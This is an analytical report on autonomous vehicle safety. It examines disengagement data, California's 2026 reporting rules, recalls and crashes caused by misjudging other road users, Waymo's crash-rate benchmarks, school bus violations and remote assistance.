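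Companies made some of these criticisms themselves. Kyle Vogt, a founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, called it "a myth" that disengagements meaningfully indicate whether a vehicle is ready for commercial use (Claims Journal, 2020). Vogt had an interest in saying so, but the problems with the data support his point.

### Thirty takeovers with the logs open

Researchers can learn much more from a disengagement when they have the car's internal records. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a Volkswagen van running Autoware, an open-source driving program. The van covered 236 km on a route with city streets, rural roads and a stretch of highway, and had 30 disengagements, about one every 8 km. An expert went through the logs for each disengagement to find the cause and judge how serious it was.

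Perception failures caused 12 of the disengagements, planning failures 8, hardware 3, and an error in the van's estimate of its own position 1. In the remaining 6, the van was driving safely and legally, and the safety driver took over out of caution. If a public report had listed those 6 as "driver took over near another vehicle", they would have looked like software errors.

The study has no separate category for prediction, so it can't show what share of failures came from prediction errors. Many of the planning failures were deadlocks, in which the van stopped safely behind a parked vehicle and couldn't find a way to continue. These may still involve a judgement about intention. A vehicle standing in the lane might be parked, or its driver might be about to move off, and the van should go around only if it is parked. A researcher would need the van's forecast as well as its position to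 know whether it had misjudged the other vehicle.

### The rules that replaced disengagement reports

California dropped disengagement reports when it updated its regulations on 28 April 2026. Companies now report crashes, miles driven, and four kinds of event. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists the reports each permit requires.

| Event | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
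| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing, with or without a driver |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing and deployment |
| System failure | A malfunction keeps the software from driving reliably, and a human takes over | Testing with a driver, and deployed cars that rely on a human as backup |
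| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer sees an alleged traffic violation | Testing and deployment |

The DMV scheduled monthly reports to start on 26 August 2026 and set 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports. Police could issue notices from 1 July.

Hard braking is the most promising measure for finding misread intentions, because the company must also report what type of object triggered it. A car may brake hard because a pedestrian it expected to stay on the kerb steps out, or because it wrongly expects her to step out. Combined with the mileage reports, the data could show whether a company's cars brake hard for pedestrians more or less often as the software changes.

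A car may brake hard because its software wrongly predicted what someone would do, because its sensors detected someone late, or because a child ran out from behind a van and no forecast could have helped. The details required in disengagement reports don't separate these cases. They would be much easier to tell apart if the reports also included what the software had predicted a second or two before the car braked.

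The thresholds also exclude many encounters with pedestrians, because most residential streets have limits below 35 mph. In the earlier example of the woman at the kerb, the car braked at exactly 5 m/s², so the braking would not have been reported even on a faster road. Deployed robotaxis are exempt from reporting hard braking.

Immobilization reports should cover the worst cases of a car freezing, but not a robotaxi that blocks a lane for several minutes and then drives off by itself. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. The new definition would include only the stops where someone had to retrieve the car or drive it away.

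Of the four measures, only police notices are meant to track whether a car follows the rules that other people rely on. A Waymo that drove past Geoffrey Fowler while he had one foot in the crosswalk wouldn't have braked hard or become stuck, but an officer who saw it could now issue a notice. The number of notices will depend heavily on where officers happen to be looking, and the regulations set no specific penalty.

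System-failure reports are the closest successor to the old disengagement reports, but they cover malfunctions, and software that wrongly predicts that a cyclist will wait may be working as designed. Under the old rules, a company could write "incorrect behavior prediction" on the form. The new rules have no obvious place for that entry unless the mistake also leads to one of the other reportable events.

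## Which crashes and recalls came from mispredicting other road users?

Recall filings often include details that disengagement reports omit, and some describe what the software predicted just before a crash. A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. This applies to defects in driving software too, although the company has usually installed the fix by the time it files.

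A car can misjudge another road user in several ways. It may fail to detect or recognise them, which is a perception fault. It may predict their physical motion wrongly, for example by expecting a trailer to move like a car. It may also misjudge their intention or miss a convention, which here includes written traffic rules. A better model of people would help mainly with intention and convention.

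### A bus in 2016 and a pedestrian in 2018

In February 2016, a Google test car was preparing to turn right in Mountain View, California, when it came to sandbags at the edge of a wide lane. To get around them, it moved back towards the middle of the lane, in front of a city bus coming from behind. Google said the software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver also expected the bus to yield, but it kept going, and the car hit the side of the bus at about 2 mph.

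This crash came from mispredicting the bus driver's intention. The software located the bus correctly but wrongly predicted that its driver would make room. Google then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

Two years later, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time, it discarded the record of how she had been moving, so it never calculated that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

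Uber's car was traveling at about 44 mph and was roughly 110 m from the pedestrian when it first detected her. With a half-second response and braking at 5 m/s², it needed less than 50 m to stop. A constant-velocity forecast would have been enough to save her if the software had kept track of her, so the main fault was in perception. A second fault was in how the software treated road conventions, because it did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

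### Wrong about what a driver would do

In June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph, where the limit was 25 mph, in a lane reserved for buses and cars turning right. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard in the junction. The other driver left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side.

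The prediction was reasonable, since most drivers in a right-turn lane turn right. But the oncoming car's speed was evidence against a turn, because a car limited to 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration has to slow to about 15 mph to take a corner with a 12 m radius.

Suppose that 95% of drivers in the lane turn right. Only 2% of those drivers are still doing 40 mph so close to the corner, compared with half of the drivers who go straight. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a driver doing 40 mph will turn is only 43%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the speed could have cast doubt on a prediction based on the lane. Schumann and colleagues' simulated drivers do something similar when they stop trusting a driver who has already broken a rule.

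Cruise argued that its car had faced two risks and avoided the worse one, a head-on collision. The police found the speeding driver most at fault. Cruise reported only one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. It still stopped its fleet from making these turns until it had updated the software. Cruise said the updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

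In April 2025, a car in Las Vegas was edging out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty robotaxi run by Zoox, which Amazon owns. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash that followed to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would pull out. The robotaxi planned its path around that prediction, but the car stopped. Claims Journal reported that the robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. Nobody was hurt.

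Cruise's software predicted that a driver would follow the rule for the lane, but the driver broke it. Zoox's software predicted that a driver leaving a driveway would pull out in front of traffic, which drivers aren't supposed to do, but the driver waited. Programming both systems to assume more rule-following, or less, would have prevented at most one of the crashes.

Someone edging out of a driveway usually wants to join the road, so Zoox's software may have predicted the driver's goal correctly, but it mispredicted whether the driver would go now or wait for a gap. According to the filing, both the prediction and the software's confidence in it were at fault. A contingency planner could have slowed the car until the driver's choice was clear.

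Zoox found in simulations that the problem arose only above 40 mph, so two days after the crash it resumed driverless service, limited to areas where its cars stayed below that speed. Under the same braking assumptions as before, a car needs about 41 m to stop from 40 mph and about 25 m from 30 mph. Zoox released the corrected software to all 270 affected vehicles about a week later.

### Wrong about how a vehicle moves

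Two other recalls were attributed to prediction errors, but avoiding those errors didn't require any insight into people. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of a two-section articulated bus in San Francisco. As the bus pulled out of a stop, its rear section blocked the car's view of the front one. The bus then slowed. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software predicted that the rear section would follow the hidden front section, which it treated as still moving forward, so the car braked too late.

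The software gave more weight to a prediction about something out of view than to the visible back of the bus, which was getting closer. A simpler program that tracked only the rear section would probably have done better, as would a distance rule such as RSS.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions with the same pickup in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo approaching from behind wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was injured.

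The pickup had no driver whose intentions could affect its path. It followed the tow truck, though its front wheels were turned to one side. Waymo called the arrangement exceptionally rare, which is probably true. But every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one car's mistake can recur in another, as it did in the second crash, whereas a second human driver may well judge the truck correctly.

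### The filings of 2026

None of the 2026 recalls described here lists prediction as the cause, although one comes close. Avride runs autonomous cars in Texas, some of which carry passengers through Uber, with an operator in the driver's seat. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 Avride crashes (*Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness*, 2026). Videos showed Avride's cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles entering their lane and hitting stationary objects. NHTSA thought the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

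Avride recalled its software that August. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) gives the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The software may have predicted that the other drivers would make room, but it could equally have gotten their positions wrong or planned badly with a correct forecast. The updates that fixed the problem restricted sideways moves and blocked lane changes when the software detected a possible conflict. Avride therefore seems to have relied on making the software more cautious, whatever the original mistake was.

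Other recalls concern the conventions people use to direct traffic. Waymo filed two in November 2026, covering 4,488 vehicles, one for driving into closed freeway lanes and the other for not staying stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo counted 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. It had already recalled software in July over freeway construction zones (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). To obey a police officer's raised hand, a car has to recognise the signal and know that it overrides a green light, but it doesn't have to know what the officer is thinking.

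Some recalls have little or nothing to do with other people's behaviour. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the hazard was a flooded road. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) was filed after a robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) covered cars that might start moving after losing track of someone lying right beside them.

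### The child near a school in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The empty car then turned left into the next street and hit a 9-year-old pupil crossing in the middle of the block. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), places the crash in a school zone on a road with a 25 mph limit.

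The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo told the regulator that she had minor injuries. Using its model of human drivers, the company estimated that a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

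The comparison is probably right about reaction time, but it seems to assume that the human would have been driving at the Waymo's speed. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) is about what happened before the car reacted. The regulator noted that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It opened an investigation into whether the car had used "appropriate caution" in those circumstances.

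If the car had started braking equally hard at the same place from 15.9 mph instead of 17 mph, it would have stopped just before it reached her. Constant braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. By Waymo's figures, that amount was 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9.

The same reasoning applies to Waymo's hypothetical driver. Suppose the driver takes one second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². If that driver hits the child at 14 mph after starting from 17 mph, they would have stopped in time if they had been travelling at about 14 mph. So an attentive person who had slowed by 3 mph on seeing the school and the double-parked cars might have avoided her, despite reacting more slowly than the software. These calculations ignore the movement of the child, who would have been somewhere else by the time a slower car arrived.

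Some careful drivers would surely have slowed down that much, especially after stopping outside the school a moment earlier. But 17 mph was already well below the limit, and plenty of parents in a hurry drive faster than that. A writer at The Autopian thought that a human would probably have hit the child too. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) accepts that software would react faster but says "it's not that simple". Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports that labour leaders criticised the company and that critics wanted its service suspended.

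The software couldn't see the child until she was already running out, so better prediction of her intention would not have helped. A human driver couldn't have seen her any sooner. The useful knowledge was that children run out from between parked cars at drop-off, which is a reason to slow down at that place and time. Drivers use the same kind of common sense when they slow down for a ball that rolls into the road.

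A company could put much of this into a simple rule, such as driving at 10 mph past double-parked cars near a school at drop-off time. To follow it, the car would need a map, a clock and a way to recognise double parking, but no theory of mind. The rule would also delay passengers and the traffic behind. If investigators conclude that the car should have been going slower, the fault will be that it didn't know how drivers are expected to behave near a school. That knowledge is closer to knowing a convention than to modelling what a particular person intends.

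### Why do people drive into the back of these cars?

In all these cases, software misjudged a road user or a place, but people may misjudge autonomous vehicles too. Among 970 crash reports filed in California between 2014 and March 2026, the most common type of crash, at 27.4%, was another vehicle hitting a stopped autonomous vehicle from behind. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* similarly found that the most representative pattern in 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 was a "collision following AV stop".

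Some of these crashes may have happened because the driver behind misread what the autonomous car was going to do. Zoox's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30610-11097* (2025) describes a car turning right at a red light in Las Vegas. It began to move, stopped again for cross traffic, and had just restarted when the car behind ran into it. The driver behind may have seen it set off, looked left for traffic and assumed that it had gone. In Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-13977* (2026), the Waymo was waiting at a railway crossing where the gates had lifted but the red lights were still flashing. The Waymo and the SUV stopped behind it then collided. Many human drivers would have set off when the gates went up, and the SUV's driver may have expected the Waymo to do so.

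In other crashes, the autonomous vehicle did nothing unusual. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-14456* (2026) describes a Waymo that was stopped at a red light in San Francisco in March 2026 when an SUV that had stopped behind it rolled forward into it.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

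| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Standing at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Other | 1 |

Drivers seem most likely to misread a Waymo ahead of them when it yields, because they may not see a reason to stop. Only six crashes happened while a Waymo was yielding. Some of the 24 crashes at signs and lights could also have involved misreading, since a car that waits longer than usual at a stop sign can surprise the driver behind.

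*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that rear-end crashes are the most common type of collision between human-driven vehicles, though they account for only about 5% of deaths. Waymo's cars had 14 actual rear-end collisions in that data, and in eight of them the Waymo was hit while stopped at a traffic control or slowing gradually.

A fleet that avoids other kinds of crash will also have a larger share of rear-end ones. Suppose that human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and that in 30 of them they are hit from behind. If autonomous vehicles avoided 80% of the other 70 but none of the 30, they would have 44 crashes over the same distance. The share in which they were hit from behind would be 68% instead of 30%, even though they were hit from behind no more often than human drivers.

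The rate per mile is therefore a better test, and it counts against the idea that people misread Waymos unusually often. *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that other vehicles hit driverless Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars in the same areas and years. The result covers only Waymo, and some drivers may still misread its cars while other advantages, such as smoother braking, more than make up for it.

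Other companies' cars sometimes braked when they shouldn't have, partly because they misjudged the people behind or beside them. In April 2024, a Zoox test car in San Francisco braked hard because it wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle passing between lanes, and the motorcycle hit it from behind. Four days earlier in Las Vegas, another Zoox car braked unnecessarily for a cyclist beside it and a motorcyclist ran into it, according to Zoox (2025). NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that the company's cars had contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users such as motorcyclists, and that three of the collisions involved injuries.

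Cruise had a similar problem with vehicles and cyclists that approached quickly from behind. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists three possible causes: a wrong prediction of where the vehicle or cyclist was going, less precise sensing at close range, and a mistaken reaction to something ahead. The company identified eight collisions that might be related. It also gave the regulator data showing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers.

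When an autonomous car stops with a clear road ahead and is hit from behind, the driver behind may have read the situation correctly, since there was no reason to expect a stop. A report that an autonomous car was rear-ended therefore doesn't show which of the two misjudged the other. Legal fault is also a poor guide, because it usually falls on the driver behind.

### How the cases divide

This list groups the crashes and recalls by their main fault. It also includes Waymo's December 2025 recall of cars that started moving again before a school bus had finished loading.

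| Main fault | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Uber in Tempe (2018); Zoox and a person lying beside the car (2025); Zoox at a fire scene (2026) | 3 |
| Physical motion | Cruise and the jointed bus (2023); Waymo and the towed pickup (2024) | 2 |
| Intention | Google and the bus (2016); Cruise's left turn (2022); Zoox and the car in the driveway (2025) | 3 |
| Convention | Waymo and school buses (2025); Waymo and police hand signals (2026) | 2 |
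| Mixed or unclear | Hard braking by Cruise (2024) and Zoox (2025); Avride's lane changes (2026); Waymo in construction zones and closed lanes (two recalls, 2026) | 5 |
| Road conditions | Waymo on a flooded road (2026) | 1 |

The Santa Monica crash is missing because people still disagree about whether the software did anything wrong.

Misjudged intentions clearly cause collisions, but in all three of those cases the car also planned around a single prediction of what a driver would do. A planner that allowed for a second possibility might have avoided the crash without predicting the driver's behavior any better. The two faults involving convention are harder to fix with caution alone, because a car must also determine when it may set off again.

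The sample is too small and selective to show how common each fault is. A recall usually follows a crash or pressure from the regulator. Cruise filed its left-turn recall after NHTSA suggested it, and filed its hard-braking recall despite disagreeing with the agency's conclusion. Zoox's preliminary view was that its hard braking wasn't a defect. Companies also choose how to describe the cause, as they did with disengagements. There is usually no recall when a car holds up traffic at a crosswalk because it wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will step out.

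## How safe are driverless fleets, and which human signals do they still miss?

Calculating how often driverless cars crash requires knowing how far they drove, so individual crashes and recalls aren't enough. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Its cars have a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers do. But they have also driven past stopped school buses, entered closed freeway lanes and blocked an ambulance, and mistakes like these rarely affect the crash figures.

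### The record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It includes every crash, whoever caused it.

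| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so luck could have played a part. But the usual 95% range for a count of three ends just below nine, and even nine crashes would be a reduction of about 84%. The cars had about one injury crash with a pedestrian for every 39 million miles.

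### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets, which excludes freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city and tend to be higher in dense areas.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company records every crash involving one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with the second rate. Using the first would make a fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is, since the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

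Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for crashes that nobody reports to the police. It has to tell NHTSA about any crash in which someone alleges an injury, while human drivers leave about 32% of injury crashes unreported, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the serious-injury benchmark this way, so the correction can't have inflated the 95% figure.

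The comparison covers only places where Waymo chose to operate, none of which gets much snow. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, since nobody records how many miles they drive. But a study of insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than for the newest ones, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

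Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on the roads, or 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would involve about 3.4 deaths. A fleet half as deadly would average 1.7, but by chance it would still have three or more deaths about a quarter of the time. These are national figures, and the rate on city streets may differ.

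Waymo does these calculations itself, but it uses crash reports that the law requires it to file and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. They still have to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures.

### A separate count by the insurance institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers took the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents away from public roads and crashes in which the automation was switched off. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

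Waymo had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

The 68% figure may well be too low, because IIHS counted human crashes only if they appeared in police records, which omit about half of all crashes. But it counted a Waymo crash if a reasonable person would have reported it, whether or not anyone did.

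Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years, and the IIHS figure includes many crashes without injuries. Waymo's benchmark also gives extra weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Both comparisons favour Waymo, but the size of its advantage in San Francisco depends considerably on the method.

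IIHS independently examined Waymo's crashes in *Rise of the machines*, but it had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions written by the companies. According to the study, reading every description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

No comparable rates exist for the other operators. Over the same period, IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, 10 involving Zoox vehicles and 10 involving those of other companies, some of them with a safety driver on board. Without the mileage, we can't tell from these counts whether a company's safety record is good or bad.

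### Why do these cars crash less?

Waymo's record shows that present methods, including predicting what other road users will do, are enough for a low crash rate on these streets. Because the software uses prediction, the record can't show that a car could manage without it. It is also hard to tell how much prediction contributes to the low crash rate, because the cars differ from human drivers in other ways. They are never drunk, tired or distracted by a phone, they react quickly, and Waymo designs them to keep to the speed limit.

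Waymo's cars had 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries, compared with the 72 expected at human rates. When a car runs into a pole, there is usually nobody whose behaviour needs predicting, so attention, sobriety and speed probably account for most of that reduction.

Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell from an expected 404 to 15, and this drop accounts for almost half of the total reduction in injury crashes. Prediction could help prevent these crashes, for example by warning the car that someone is about to run a red light. But a car also avoids many intersection crashes just by never running a red light itself.

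Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A car may need little more than careful, lawful driving to avoid starting a crash. Responding to someone else's mistake takes either fast reactions or some foresight, and the 82% figure doesn't show which the software used.

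The IIHS study also found that Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A safe-distance rule such as RSS could achieve the 91% reduction without a model of intention.

Quick reactions could also explain much of the pedestrian result. In the earlier example of the woman at the kerb, responding a second sooner was enough to avoid hitting her, even without predicting that she would step out. To measure what prediction adds, a company could replay thousands of real encounters in simulation with prediction switched off. The answer would depend on how realistically the simulated people behaved.

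A low crash rate is also weak evidence that a car behaves as other people expect. The Waymos that failed to stop for Geoffrey Fowler at a crosswalk didn't hit him, so the pedestrian crash figures don't include those incidents.

### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers approaching a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out must stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymos in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly failed to do this. School officials recorded 19 cases in Austin and 6 in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

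Waymo recalled the software in December 2025, and its explanation bears on whether cars need models of intention. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a feature that keeps Waymos from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for "predicting the intended behavior of other agents". This software sometimes classified a car that was waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then moved off to clear the way.

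These cars were already predicting intentions, and a change in how they did so led to the violations. The software had evidently also recognised the bus, since the cars slowed or stopped for it. But it put keeping out of the bus's way ahead of staying stopped for it, which matters more. Better prediction of the bus's movements might have prevented some of the violations, but a firm rule to wait until the arm folds away would prevent them even when the prediction was wrong. Waymo's remedy worked in this way, by correcting the priority between the two rules.

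Waymo finished installing the software fix on 17 November 2025 and said the fault had caused no collisions. It believed the new software handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported another violation on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

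A violation in January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that met an oncoming school bus on an Austin street with no median. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

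This time the car had a suitable rule, but its perception couldn't establish whether the rule applied, and the person who was supposed to settle that got it wrong. A bystander would have seen the same behaviour as in the autumn, when a car also stopped for a bus and then left too early. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was loading, which gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers but doesn't make the car's behaviour legal or safe.

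On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy had worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency's filing dates "a majority" of the incidents to after 17 November 2025, but NHTSA is keeping the total confidential. Waymo said it had received no citations since March. Another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

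Most of the violations came after the remedy, so it didn't end them, but it may still have reduced their rate. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the remedy was longer. If there were, for example, 10 violations in the two months before the remedy and 12 in the four months after, most would have come after it, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by 40%. If the later violations mostly resembled the one in January, the software change may have fixed the original fault but left a different one in place.

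A company can also avoid situations that its cars don't handle reliably. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. He asks what standard a company should use to decide when to take its cars off the road, given documented proof that its software is breaking traffic laws.

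### Police signals, ambulances and closed lanes

The November 2026 recall over police hand signals also involved cars that didn't stay stopped. A traffic light turns green when cars can go, but an officer who has raised a hand to stop them decides when the wait is over, and may show it by waving, by turning to face other traffic or by walking away.

Even if a car can recognize an officer's gesture and apply the rule that it overrides a green light, it may also have to determine who the gesture is for. An officer facing two lanes of waiting cars may be waving to only one of them. Drivers usually work out which one from where the officer is looking and which lane has room to move. That requires some understanding of what the officer is trying to achieve, though much less than a full theory of mind.

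Waymos have had trouble with other people who direct traffic too. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that documented hundreds of alleged incidents through police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and videos. San Francisco residents described close calls involving crossing guards, schoolchildren and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is probably true, but we can't calculate an incident rate from complaints, and there is no benchmark for how often human drivers ignore crossing guards.

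Emergency scenes may require more understanding of people. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin (OECD, *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns*, 2026). City officials called a public safety meeting about the incident, which Waymo declined to attend.

Drivers learn to pull over and stop when they hear a siren, but in a narrow or crowded street, a stopped car may block the ambulance. The driver has to work out where the ambulance is trying to go and clear that path, perhaps by reversing or driving onto the kerb. A driverless car could fail because it didn't detect the ambulance, had no rule that allowed these manoeuvres, or didn't understand which path the ambulance needed. The public accounts of the Austin incident don't include the software's records, so nobody outside Waymo can tell which of these was the cause.

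A fix for one of these situations can make another worse. An ambulance and a school bus are both large vehicles with flashing lights, but a car should move out of the way of the ambulance and stay stopped for the bus. If it moves too readily, it may drive past the bus while children are crossing. Stopping isn't always the cautious choice either, because a stopped car may block the ambulance.

Closed freeway lanes seem to be a simpler problem. FOX 26 Houston's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026) describes cars in California and Arizona that failed to identify closed construction zones and drove into them. According to the recall report's timeline in Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, there was one event on 11 April 2026, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving and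 took other precautions. It stopped all freeway driving on 19 May and published the recall in June, before it had found a permanent remedy.

Cones and closure signs are messages from the people who put them there, but a car can obey them without knowing what those people were thinking. It has to detect the cones and recognise that together they close a lane. This mainly requires perception, plus the convention that a row of cones is a barrier even if a car could fit through the gaps. Koopman argues that a company that put safety first would have investigated after the first event instead of waiting for more events. Waymo's second recall over closed lanes, in November, suggests that even this comparatively simple problem was hard to fix permanently.

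These failures occurred on freeways, so they would not have counted in Waymo's published comparison even if someone had been hurt.

### How remote staff help the cars

When a situation is ambiguous to a Waymo's software, the car can send a question to a person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these remote assistance agents answer specific requests and don't continuously watch the cars or drive them. The software decides whether to use the answer. Waymo's reply to an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey describes tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Answers take seconds on average, and the car keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits.

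Most other companies describe a similar arrangement. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's autonomous trucks are designed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. Tesla's staff can go further and drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

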